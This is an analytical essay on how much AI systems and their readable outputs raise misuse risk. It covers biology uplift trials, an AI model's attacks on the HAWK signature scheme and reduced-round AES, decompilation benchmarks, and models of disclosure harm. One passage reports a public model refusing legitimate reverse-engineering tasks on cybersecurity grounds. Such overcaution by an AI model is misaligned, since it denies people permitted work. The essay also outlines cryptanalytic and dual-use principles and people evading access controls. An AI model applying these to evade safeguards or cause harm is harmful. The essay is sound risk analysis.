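In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no hands-on laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. From June to August 2025, participants came to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions, where they worked alone. They received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI, but no technical instruction.

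The researchers' five tasks stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless substitute as the product. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants chose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. Staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

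The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. At the start, these models were from the same generation as those Zhang and colleagues tested. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available near the end.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the central tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance alone could easily produce this difference. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% and 12%.

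With only nine successes in all, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so it would probably have detected an effect as large as the one found at the computer.

The details suggest a smaller effect. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and on average they succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached each step but one. Pooling all the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it is still a better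 summary than "no effect", which is how a reader might take the headline figures.

### Why the two trials disagree

The two trials used similar models and similar people, so the main difference must be the task. Participants at the computer were finished once they had a correct answer, while those in the laboratory still had to carry it out by hand, keep cells alive for days and notice when something had gone wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, which suggests that watching someone handle a cell culture conveys things that a written explanation does not.

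A sequence of tasks also dilutes any help that reaches only some of them. Suppose beginners succeed at three stages with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 30%, independently of one another. The chance of completing all three is

0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 5.4%

If an AI model raises the first probability to 75%, the overall probability rises only to 6.8%. In a group of 77, that is about one more person succeeding. These numbers are invented, but the real trial had a similar pattern. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, while few people in either group completed the remaining steps.

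A lack of tacit knowledge explains only part of the difficulty, because the models also gave bad advice. Hong and colleagues noticed that the models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but frequently recommended the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to have chosen the right ones. Beginners often can't catch mistakes that an expert might, and in a laboratory a mistake may take days to become apparent.

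In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, including correct recommendations for assembling DNA where a 2025 model had been wrong.

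This barrier may weaken as models improve, because some of the beginners failed at least partly through mistakes in explicit knowledge, which newer models make less often, and not only through a lack of manual skill. However, Rodriguez and colleagues assessed written advice, so their analysis does not measure how many more beginners would finish the work with a 2026 model.

Other recent evidence suggests that some of the difficulty remains. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI models the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a decision point and asked them to choose the next experiment. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier results well but rarely made the right choice, although a one-sentence hint was enough to show that they had the necessary knowledge. The skill they lacked resembles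 the judgement that the weapons designers described. The criteria were based on what each laboratory decided, so a model could lose points for choosing a sensible alternative.

Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (September 2026), reports on a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which similarly found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less with laboratory experiments. In the survey *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026), a pioneer of robot scientists, still ranks people above AI systems in "tacit experimental understanding". King also describes self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses experiments and robots perform them. Someone with access to one would need less manual skill, much as laboratories with a PCR machine no longer need people with exceptional manual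 skill.

Security specialists tend to be more worried than the laboratory trial alone would justify. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will do so within two to three years. They thought the main threat was that AI would help less skilled people. The trial offers only weak support for that view for models from mid-2025, but the view is a forecast about later models and may prove right. Repeating the trial would be useful. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends doing so every six months, but warns that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effect.

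### What a document can do without an assistant

Both trials tested interactive help, whereas a transparent artifact is a fixed text. One result from the computer trial allows a rough comparison between the two. Beginners with AI did better than beginners without it on seven of the eight benchmarks. The exception was a set of expert-level virology design problems, for which Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the published paper that contained the underlying method. On these problems, participants with AI scored 53.4% and those without it scored 58.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

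The researchers suspected that the paper had removed the AI group's advantage, because participants no longer had to find the method, only to interpret it. If so, a good document can replace an AI model when the hard part is finding out what to do. The evidence is weak, because the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions for these problems and the models sometimes refused to help. But the idea fits the history of the Soviet bomb. Soviet designers learned from Fuchs's documents which design to build and that it would work. This spared them much of the search, but they still had to learn how to build it.

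A static artifact can supply the goal, the exact values and the reasoning behind them, but it does little for a reader whose attempt fails for a reason the author did not foresee. That reader needs to describe what happened and get a diagnosis. An AI model, unlike a document, can offer one, although in 2025 it was often wrong. The full record of discovery, level 6 on the disclosure scale, comes closer to providing this help than the finished design does, because it includes the failed attempts. A company might publish such a record to be open without considering that it also helps readers troubleshoot.

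Neither a document nor an assistant supplies materials. In their laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues gave participants an equipped laboratory and a stocked inventory, simplified some tasks, and never asked anyone to join the steps into one continuous process. The trial may therefore make the whole process look easier than it is. Outside a trial, people would have to find a laboratory and obtain everything themselves, and a supplier or colleague might become suspicious.

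The need for practice is the part of the barrier that varies most from reader to reader. A beginner who obtains a dangerous design still lacks nearly everything else, while a trained biologist with a laboratory already has the skill, the equipment and a plausible reason to order supplies, and may lack only the design. The trials of 2026 studied beginners, so they are little guide to how much trained biologists would gain from a static document, which is probably far more. Virologists debated how much of the bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012 such readers should see, and the same concern has led some researchers to release data on AI-designed proteins in tiers.

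Trained readers are a practical concern. According to Bettelheim and Owens, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had disrupted five attempts to use its models in ways that could support biological weapons. In two, researchers wanted help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses. The company did not see the cases as evidence of an imminent threat from its models. It was more concerned that state-linked research efforts, whose purposes are hard to judge from outside, routinely got around its access controls. GovAI has called for researchers to start piloting trials of how much AI helps experts. Those trials could include a group that receives only a readable design, which would measure the artifact's hazard separately from that of the model that wrote it.

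## How design principles travel beyond the artifact

A trained reader can learn from a design why it works, which is more useful than the design itself. A burglar with a copied key can open one door, but a burglar who learns that a locksmith cuts every key to match the customer's house number can open any door that locksmith has fitted, and can explain the trick to a friend in a sentence. If one customer changes the lock, the copied key becomes worthless, but the trick still works on the other doors.

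What an attacker learns from a patch is mostly like the copied key, because it concerns one flaw and loses value as people install the patch. In July 2026 Anthropic published two results in cryptography that are closer to the locksmith's rule. Both came from Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that had turned patches into exploits. It had earlier found mistakes in how programmers wrote cryptographic software, but these results concerned the mathematics that such software relies on.

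### A symmetry in HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message or website is genuine. The signer keeps a private key for signing and publishes a public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. The scheme is secure only if nobody can work out the private key from the public one. HAWK's designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break most of the signature schemes now in use. They entered it in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition, and in May 2026 it was one of nine candidates to reach the third round, according to The Hacker News (2026).

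HAWK's public key describes a lattice, a regular grid of points, in a thousand or more dimensions. The owner can use the private key to line this grid up with a much simpler one. An attacker has to find that alignment, which gets harder very quickly as the number of dimensions rises.

A symmetry of a grid is a movement that puts every point where another point was, such as a quarter turn of squared paper. *HAWK* (van Gent and Pulles, 2025), a paper that shares the scheme's name, had shown that anyone who knew a symmetry beyond the obvious ones could solve a problem half the size instead. Pulles was one of HAWK's designers. Nobody knew how to find such a symmetry, and van Gent and Pulles said at the time that their result did not affect HAWK.

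The number system from which HAWK builds its grid has three mirror-like rearrangements, each of which undoes itself when repeated. Straznickas and Weis write in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that all the earlier attacks of this kind that they knew of used the same one. Mythos Preview used a different one, which led to a smaller grid that anyone can compute from the public key. The shortest vectors in that grid supply the missing symmetry.

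HAWK's designers estimated that recovering a private key would take 2^150 elementary operations at the smaller of the two proposed key sizes and 2^288 at the larger. Straznickas and Weis lowered these figures to at most 2^108 and 2^182. A less rigorous estimate, using the designers' own method, gives about 2^81 and 2^147, which is close to Anthropic's summary that the attack halves the strength of the key. Halving an exponent reduces the work to its square root, so a trillion steps become a million. Both proposed sizes are still impractical to attack. The researchers ran the whole attack only on HAWK-256, a weakened version that the designers provide as a target, and recovered two private keys in a few hours each on one server.

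The discovery took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage, according to Anthropic. Several copies of the model worked together. One copy dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but another worked out how to use it. The person directing them had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and announced it publicly on 28 July. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company newsletter, an outside cryptographer confirmed the attack within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement. Doubling the size of the keys would have restored HAWK's strength but reduced its efficiency, which was its main attraction. No product had to change, because HAWK was still a candidate.

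### A fingerprint for AES

The other result concerns AES, the most widely used cipher for keeping data secret. AES-128 scrambles each block of data in ten rounds of the same procedure, mixing in material from the key each time. Cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to gauge its safety margin. The model improved an attack on a seven-round version.

In attacks of this type, the attacker prepares an enormous table that describes the middle rounds, then guesses some bytes of the key to strip away the outer rounds and looks up what remains in the table. A byte has 256 possible values, so each byte the attacker doesn't have to guess can cut the work by a factor of up to 256.

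In 2010 Orr Dunkelman, Nathan Keller and Adi Shamir noticed that one of the unknown bytes affects only the order of the values the attacker looks up. They compared the values without regard to order, so the byte no longer mattered at that stage.

Mythos Preview extended this principle to a second byte, which changes the values themselves in a regular way. The model found a quantity that stays the same whatever the unknown byte is. Temperature readings work similarly. Readings of 10, 15 and 30 degrees Celsius are 50, 59 and 86 in Fahrenheit, and the second gap is three times the first on both scales. Someone who doesn't know which scales were used can still compare the gaps this way.

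Nasr and Carlini, in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, estimate that the new attack takes between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 encryptions, down from 2^99 for an attack published in 2013. In theory, that is 200 to 800 times faster. Nobody can run either attack in full, so Nasr and Carlini timed the main components of both on one machine. The timings implied a speedup of about 360 times over the 2013 attack as published, and about 115 times over the same attack with the model's other optimisations added. The new principle therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the gain.

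The attack is useless against real traffic. It covers three fewer rounds than the actual cipher, and the attacker must also get the key's owner to encrypt 2^105 chosen blocks. At a terabyte per second, just transmitting them would take about 20 trillion years, according to *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), an independent explanation of the result. Nasr and Carlini acknowledge that collecting the data remains the bottleneck, so this version's overall complexity has not fallen. A variant that balances data, time and memory lowers the largest of the three from 2^99 to 2^96.3.

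This result also cost about $100,000. The model found the main idea after three days of searching and refined the attack over a few more. Two researchers then took nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct. In tests, they recovered every key on a miniature cipher and all 50 keys on seven-round AES, though the AES test skipped the two steps that were too large to perform.

### What the releases gave away

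Anthropic published much more than the news that the attacks existed. The table places each release on the scale of disclosure levels.

| Release | Level | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement of further attacks, without their methods | 2 | Which shortened ciphers the model can attack, and roughly at what cost |
| CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 test problems | 2 | Which schemes to try, and how to tell whether an attack on them works |
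| Papers on HAWK and AES | 5 | How the attacks work, and why |
| Demonstration code | 5 | Programs to run, study and adapt |
| The model's reasoning when it found the AES idea | 6 | What it tried and rejected on the way |

The further attacks include one on a shortened version of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The model can recover a key from 13 of LEA's 24 rounds in under an hour on a desktop computer, whereas the best published attack needs 2^86 operations. A cryptographer who reads this learns that a practical method exists and how well it performs, but not how it works. Bostrom would call that an idea hazard, but it is a small one because the full cipher is unaffected.

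The HAWK paper best shows how a principle can be applied to new targets, because Straznickas and Weis worked out where else it applies. They give an exact test for whether a number system has a suitable second rearrangement. They prove the full attack only for the kind of number system HAWK uses, but expect the idea to weaken many designs based on other kinds. For designs that pass the test, they describe a related attack that should still make them somewhat easier to break. They also explain why the attack does not carry over to Falcon, a related signature scheme much closer to general use.

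Someone with only a compiled copy of the demonstration program could recover HAWK-256 keys and do little else, but the paper's readers know which other schemes to examine. That knowledge is just as useful to designers, who can now choose number systems that avoid the problem. NIST held its competition to find such weaknesses before deployment.

The most widely useful lesson from the account of the AES discovery may be that someone who is not an expert in cryptography can, through persistence alone, get a strong result from a model that says there is none to find. At first the model kept concluding that people had studied AES too thoroughly to leave anything easy to find. The researcher replied that models tend to assume a problem is impossible and do not try, and later refused to let it switch to an easier cipher. Anthropic published these messages, along with the model's reasoning, which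 most companies keep hidden. Readers could try the same approach in any field.

### How cryptographers judged the results

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that the HAWK result was very meaningful because the scheme had had a real chance of becoming a standard. He considered the AES result interesting for its technique but only a small step, and doubted the speedup would survive if someone worked out every detail. In *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier called the results early but worth watching.

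Green was worried because the attack on HAWK needed no fundamentally new mathematics. It extended "a bunch of tools that were lying around and well-known". Van Gent and Pulles had published the most important of these tools in 2025. In its report on the second round, NIST had asked for more analysis of this problem, while noting that earlier techniques did not seem to apply. Specialists therefore had the principle and knew where to try it, but none published an attack until an AI model read the same literature.

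The hazard of a published principle therefore depends on who reads it, and that can change long after publication. Nobody can predict from a paper's contents alone what a better reader will do with it in a few years. AI models other than Anthropic's are becoming better readers too. CryptanalysisBench tested five, including the open-weight model GLM-5.2. The models broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes with known practical attacks, according to the abstract reproduced on Schneier on Security. Some of that may be recall, since the attacks were public, but the models also found apparently new flaws in two other designs.

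Green's other concern was verification. Models are good at producing real results, he wrote, but even better at producing ones that merely look real. Anyone could check the HAWK attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovered a key, but checking the AES attack required experts, and Nasr and Carlini sent an early draft to Dunkelman, Keller, Shamir and three other cryptographers for comments.

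Anthropic left open what researchers should do if a model finds an attack that immediately affects a system in use. It called for academia, government and industry to work out an answer together, and had shown them these results before publication. The HAWK case is of little help here, because HAWK's designers could simply withdraw it. A weakness in a working cipher would be present in every product that uses it, and replacing the cipher would take far longer than installing a patch. If the attack were too large to run, the discoverers might also have to show the method to outside experts to find out whether it was real, and more people would then know the principle before anyone had begun to fix the weakness.

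### Whether people learn what machines discover

Mathematicians could follow the HAWK attack because the model and its operators had written it up in the language mathematicians use. Many AI systems never put what they have learned into words. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could learn something from AlphaZero that human players did not already know.

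They began by looking for concepts inside the network. When AlphaZero considers a position, its internal state is a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a list of weights, one for each number and most of them zero. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the products gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. AlphaZero also explores many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers searched for the simplest set of weights that satisfied this condition at each step:

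score on the line AlphaZero chose ≥ score on a line it rejected

Such a concept might help explain why AlphaZero preferred one plan to another. (For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.)

Most of the concepts they found this way were of no use for teaching, so they applied two filters. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checked whether this student improved on new ones. They also required that the student not already know the concept, which alone eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter tested whether a concept was new to people, by checking whether patterns from AlphaZero's games accounted for it better than patterns from grandmasters' games did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

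Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts to them. In one example, a grandmaster developed a bishop in the natural way. AlphaZero instead used the bishop to provoke a small weakness near the enemy king, which later made it worthwhile to give up its queen for two lesser pieces.

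All four improved. Three went from 0 to 5, 4 to 7 and 3 to 5 correct answers out of 12, and the fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

Four people are too few to establish much, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. The grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange answers. A control group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped to settle this, but the researchers ran that comparison only with the AI student, which learned much less from random positions. A correct answer meant only that the player agreed with AlphaZero, and the study did not measure whether anyone played better chess afterwards. A preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), mentions players who saw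 the idea behind AlphaZero's move and considered playing it, but did not yet trust it enough to choose it.

Experience with Go suggests that people learn less when they have only the moves to study. Professionals have trained with superhuman programs for years, but the Go professor Nam Chi-hyung says that top players have not yet deduced the general principles behind the programs' moves. Another speaker describes learning from AI as developing "a gut feeling" more than reasoning through each move. (Both remarks come from an article quoted in the TalkChess forum post *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*.) Go players have roughly what a service gives at level 3, which is answers without reasons. The chess players had examples that researchers chose to illustrate a single idea, and they seem to have learned something within one short study. The cryptographers had the principle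 in writing, and one of them could confirm the HAWK attack in an afternoon.

These cases differ in too many ways to count as an experiment, but they suggest that readability greatly speeds up the transfer of principles. They also suggest that withholding the written explanation would not stop the transfer entirely, since a skilled reader can learn part of an unstated idea from well-chosen examples.

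### Microscope AI

The AlphaZero study is a small version of microscope AI, a proposal associated with Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks. Developers would train a powerful network but never let it act or give advice. Researchers would examine what it had learned about the world, and people would use that knowledge to make their own decisions. A network that never acts has fewer opportunities to deceive or harm anyone. Tegmark's plan to have one AI system rewrite another's knowledge as code relies on similar inspection, but it produces a program rather than human understanding.

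The whole purpose of microscope AI is to spread know-how, so it fails if nobody learns from it. By contrast, people could in principle have a verifier check a transparent program's code and read as little of it as possible themselves.

If the method worked in a hazardous field, people could learn hazardous principles from it just as well. Someone who wanted to misuse the drug-discovery software that Urbina and colleagues reversed needed the software itself. A general explanation of what makes molecules toxic, if researchers extracted one, could help them design safer medicines, but a malicious chemist could use it to devise new poisons without any software. The chemist would still have to make the substance, whereas someone who understands a practical attack on a cipher only needs to write a program.

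The filters that made the chess study work would increase this danger. Schut and colleagues kept the concepts that a student could learn and that people did not already have, which are the interesting ones in chess. In toxicology or virology, the same two tests would select the principles that add most to what a malicious reader could already do. Researchers would also need to test for harm, and someone would have to understand each concept before testing it.

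## What readability adds to the risk

How much a readable artifact adds to the risk depends on what a malicious reader would have had without it. If the bakery has published nothing, a rival who obtains its source code gains a lot. The rival gains less if the compiled program was already on sale and an AI model could reverse-engineer it. The rival perhaps gains nothing if the model that wrote the program would write another for anyone who asked. A warning that an artifact is dangerous to publish is therefore of little use unless its author names the alternative, which may be an unreadable copy, access to the model, or no release at all.

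### Compared with an unreadable copy

Software companies usually sell programs in compiled form. Turning a compiled program back into readable source code, called decompilation, used to be so slow that few people attempted it. Hobbyists who decompile old video games, often to modify them or run them on new machines, could spend years on a game of moderate size. In October 2026 the administrator of decomp.dev, a website where they shared tools and tracked their progress, closed it because AI had made the work too easy. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the administrator could no longer keep track of which projects people were leading. Some users took code that volunteers had recovered by hand, had an AI model finish it, and contributed little or nothing to the original project.

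TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains why this work suits AI agents well. The hobbyists want source code that compiles into a byte-for-byte copy of the original file, so an agent can check each attempt against that file and keep trying for hours without a person to grade it. Many of the projects also built on five or six years of volunteers' work, so AI often did only the last part. That can still take a lot of computing. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* reports that one developer used that many tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, to rebuild the source code of a 2009 Call of Duty game, and 83% of the functions matched the original.

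Some people copy software without looking at its code. Koebler describes "clean room" clones of games, which AI models write to behave like the originals. So anyone who can use a program may be able to reproduce what it does without learning how it works.

Famous games are a favourable test for AI models, because their training data may describe the games. For *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026), experts spent over 5,000 hours writing 19 programs from scratch, averaging about 17,000 lines each, and kept them private. They compiled these into 262 versions and gave almost half of them extra protections against analysis. Each version came with six tasks, such as working out a secret file format or finding game features that no ordinary player would come across. The table gives results for four of the eight models tested with the usual public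 safeguards.

| Model | Versions with a gradable result | All six tasks solved | Average cost per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 149 | $13.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 80 | $42.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 60 | $34.70 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 262 | 0 | $26.60 |

The extra protections stopped most models. Claude Fable 5.1 solved an average of 5.33 of the six tasks on comparable unprotected versions and 0.32 on protected ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's average fell from 4.69 to 2.50. GPT-6 Astra's fell by only 0.10, although each task it solved cost 50% more. In tests without safeguards or spending limits, GPT-6 Astra solved all six tasks on 88% of versions at the first attempt and on 99.2% within four attempts.

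Compiling a program therefore still hides a good deal from open-weight models but very little from the best model, at least for programs of this size. Commercial products can run to millions of lines, and Spence and colleagues tested no programs that large. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models are a few months behind the best models in cyber capability generally. If the same is true of reading compiled code, compiling a program may soon do little to stop a determined person from understanding it.

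Novelty protects an AI-generated artifact better than compilation alone. An artifact that rearranges familiar methods is easy to recover from a compiled copy, while one built on a new idea may stay hidden for longer. Spence and colleagues changed about 200 lines of a well-known open-source compression program, and two OpenAI models worked out every version in about ten minutes, for two or three dollars each. A private compression program of realistic size took the same models more than an hour and a half and cost $24 to $31, and they sometimes failed.

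Reconstructed source code may lack the original names or comments even if it compiles to the right bytes. A reader of the reconstructed dough program could see that it tracks how quickly the dough warms, but would have to work out why the rate of warming predicts anything.

### What unreadable code costs an inspector

An honest inspector can use the same AI models but has a harder job than an attacker, who needs only one useful flaw and can test it by trying it. To rule out backdoors, the inspector has to account for the whole program. Game hobbyists can check their work against the original file, but nobody has a complete list of backdoors to check an inspection against.

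For example, 126 of GPT-6 Astra's 1,048 attempts without safeguards fell short of full marks, and for 69 versions some attempts succeeded while others failed. Spence and colleagues had a private grader that could tell the successes from the failures, but an inspector would have to do so unaided. A model that is right in one attempt out of four is therefore less useful for certifying a program than for attacking it.

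Safeguards also hinder inspectors. The public version of GPT-6 Astra produced gradable results for only 181 of the 262 versions, mainly because it refused the others on cybersecurity grounds, even though none of the tasks involved building an exploit. An attacker with an unrestricted model would not face those refusals.

Readable code lets defenders work at scale. Ticong (2026) reports in *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* that Claude found these issues across 25 projects. They included protections that had silently stopped working and weaknesses that led to fixes in OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote servers. However, attackers could have searched the same code, and it is unclear from the count how many issues mattered.

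Keeping source code secret has not kept attackers away. According to Spence and colleagues, 46.5% of the flaws in the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities come from companies that do not release their source. That figure doesn't show whether secrecy helps, which would require a comparison with open-source software that is equally attractive to attackers. But a developer who ships only a compiled artifact gives up much of the inspection that Skalse and Tegmark wanted, while delaying mostly the weaker attackers.

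### Compared with access to the model

A company that offers a model as a service keeps control of it, but nobody can control an artifact the model wrote once it is published. Apart from that difference, the model looks much more dangerous than any single artifact, because its users can ask for the same artifact, a different one, or help when something goes wrong.

| Property | Served model | Published readable artifact |
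|---|---|---|
| New questions | The model can answer them | Readers have only what is written |
| Filtering | The company can block a request | Readers see everything |
| Monitoring | The company can see how people use it | Nobody can list the readers |
| Withdrawal | The company can close an account or retire the model | Copies remain for good |
| Cost of another use | Users pay for each new piece of work | Copying costs almost nothing |

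Companies already use this control. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first, then to its paying subscribers over the following days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. It has also split one product between the table's two columns. *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company published the code of a command-line tool for finding bugs but restricted access to the scanner behind it. Readers of the code can study and adapt the tool without getting the capability that makes it valuable.

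These controls are imperfect. State-linked biology researchers, for example, routinely got around Anthropic's access restrictions. An open-weight model has the worst property of each column, because it can answer new questions and its developer can never take it back.

If a reader does have the model, the artifact mainly saves them the cost of finding the result again. Publishing one of Claude Mythos Preview's Windows exploits would save a well-funded attacker only about $2,000. The attack on HAWK cost roughly fifty times as much to find, and anyone can read it for free in the paper. Other models can also use an artifact. A weaker open-weight model might be unable to find a result but able to apply it, in which case restricting the stronger model would not contain the results already published.

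### Compared with no release

A simple formula helps with the remaining comparison:

extra harmful successes per year = attempts per year × (success chance with the artifact − success chance without it)

Take an invented example. Ten groups a year attempt some particular harm. Each has a 5% chance of success without the artifact and a 20% chance with it:

10 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 1.5

Publication would then cause one and a half extra successes a year on average. If the owner withholds the artifact, those successes do not happen, but only until somebody else makes the same discovery. Two months of secrecy would avert

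1.5 × 2/12 = 0.25

of a success, or one success for every four such artifacts. Two months is not an unreasonable guess, since that is about how long outsiders took to rediscover quantum-computing circuits that Google had withheld. Whether a quarter of a success is worth two months of secrecy depends on the harm. For a stolen password it hardly matters, while for an engineered epidemic it could outweigh almost any benefit of publishing.

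The formula also works for the other comparisons if the starting probability is changed. Suppose an unreadable copy is already in circulation and gives each group a 17% chance of success. The readable version then adds only 10 × (0.20 − 0.17) = 0.3 successes a year. Two critics who agree on every fact about an artifact can therefore differ fivefold on how dangerous it is, because they start from different probabilities.

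Publication may also change the number of attempts. If news of the artifact attracts five more groups, the total becomes 15 × 0.20 = 3 successes a year, compared with 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 without publication. Publication then adds 2.5 successes a year instead of 1.5. Bostrom's term for the risk from this added interest is attention hazard, and an owner who considers only how much the text would help each reader will miss it.

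There are few measured values for these quantities. The uplift trials did not test documents by themselves, and attempts are even harder to count because people make them in secret. The formula is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for producing a reliable number.

### When readers prevent more harm than they cause

So far only attackers have read the artifact. Defenders may use it too, and the harm they prevent comes off the total. Suppose that they manage to protect some share of the possible targets, that attacks on those targets always fail, and that attackers choose targets at random. With 75% of targets protected, an attacker's chance falls from 20% to 5%, exactly what it was without the artifact. Above 75%, publication reduces harm. In general, the sign flips when

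share protected > 1 − (chance without the artifact ÷ chance with it)

If an artifact raised the chance only from 5% to 6%, the required share would be about 17%. The more an artifact helps an attacker, the more complete the defence has to be. It has to be more complete still when attackers can look for unprotected targets, as the PaperCut attackers did.

The delay before protection arrives also matters. Suppose that no targets are protected for the first two months after publication, and that 90% are protected from then on. Attackers have 0.25 extra successes in the first two months. After that they have 10 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.2 successes a year, which is 0.3 fewer than the original 0.5, so it takes another ten months to offset the early harm. If protection took six months to arrive, offsetting the harm would take another two and a half years, and by then defenders might have found the weakness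 in some other way.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, identified what determines whether publishing knowledge helps attackers or defenders more. The gain to attackers depends on whether they would have had the knowledge anyway, which the paper calls counterfactual possession, and whether they can absorb and apply it. The same factors apply to defenders, but publication helps them only if it also draws enough people into looking for a solution, an effective solution exists, and that solution can spread to everyone at risk.

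In the formula, counterfactual possession raises the chance of harm without the artifact, and the ability to apply the artifact raises the chance of harm with it. The remaining factors determine what share of targets defenders protect, and how soon.

Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that disclosing software flaws often favours defence, and that AI researchers had been too quick to apply this conclusion to AI. A maintainer can usually fix a software flaw once and send the fix to every user. A weakness of the human body cannot be fixed this way. A vaccine can take years to develop, and then has to be manufactured and given to each person. Some misuses of AI, such as convincing fake recordings, are closer to the biological case, because no update can stop people from believing them.

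### How software has held up

The argument about software depends on conditions that AI is changing. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions that make responsible disclosure work: attackers do not yet know of the flaw, maintainers can patch it before anyone rediscovers it, and turning the patch into an exploit takes long enough for users to update. Anthropic's measurement of how quickly Mythos Preview turns patches into exploits casts serious doubt on the third.

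Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist, maintains cohttp, a software library for web servers. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (2026), he writes that minutes after he publicly posted a proposed fix in August 2026, his server's logs showed somebody probing for that exact flaw. The timing suggests that publishing the fix helped the attackers by alerting them to the flaw. However, Madhavapeddy's own agents found an exploit from a rough description, which suggests that the attackers could have found the flaw without the fix. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes his preferred remedy, patching and releasing faster.

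A patch does not always repair the flaw. Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, interviews the co-author of a project that measured how often AI-generated patches succeed and found that half do not work. A failed patch may be worse than none, because it shows attackers where the flaw is and may lead the maintainers to believe they have fixed it.

Flaws are also found faster than people can repair them. In October 2026, a large share of websites went down amid talk of a "Vulnerability Apocalypse" in PHP, the language behind nearly 70% of the web. In *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, Quintin (2026) treated this as a reason to give open-source projects more money. Free access to the code does not by itself provide the people Shevlane and Dafoe expected to look for solutions.

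A security fix can also fail to reach users. Many projects develop new code on a main branch while their users run older released versions, and a maintainer has to copy each security fix to those versions by hand. If a fix isn't copied, anyone can read the public version to learn about a flaw that users of the older releases still have. The researcher Roi Nisimi looks for these missing fixes. Finding them used to be very hard and is now very easy, according to *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026).

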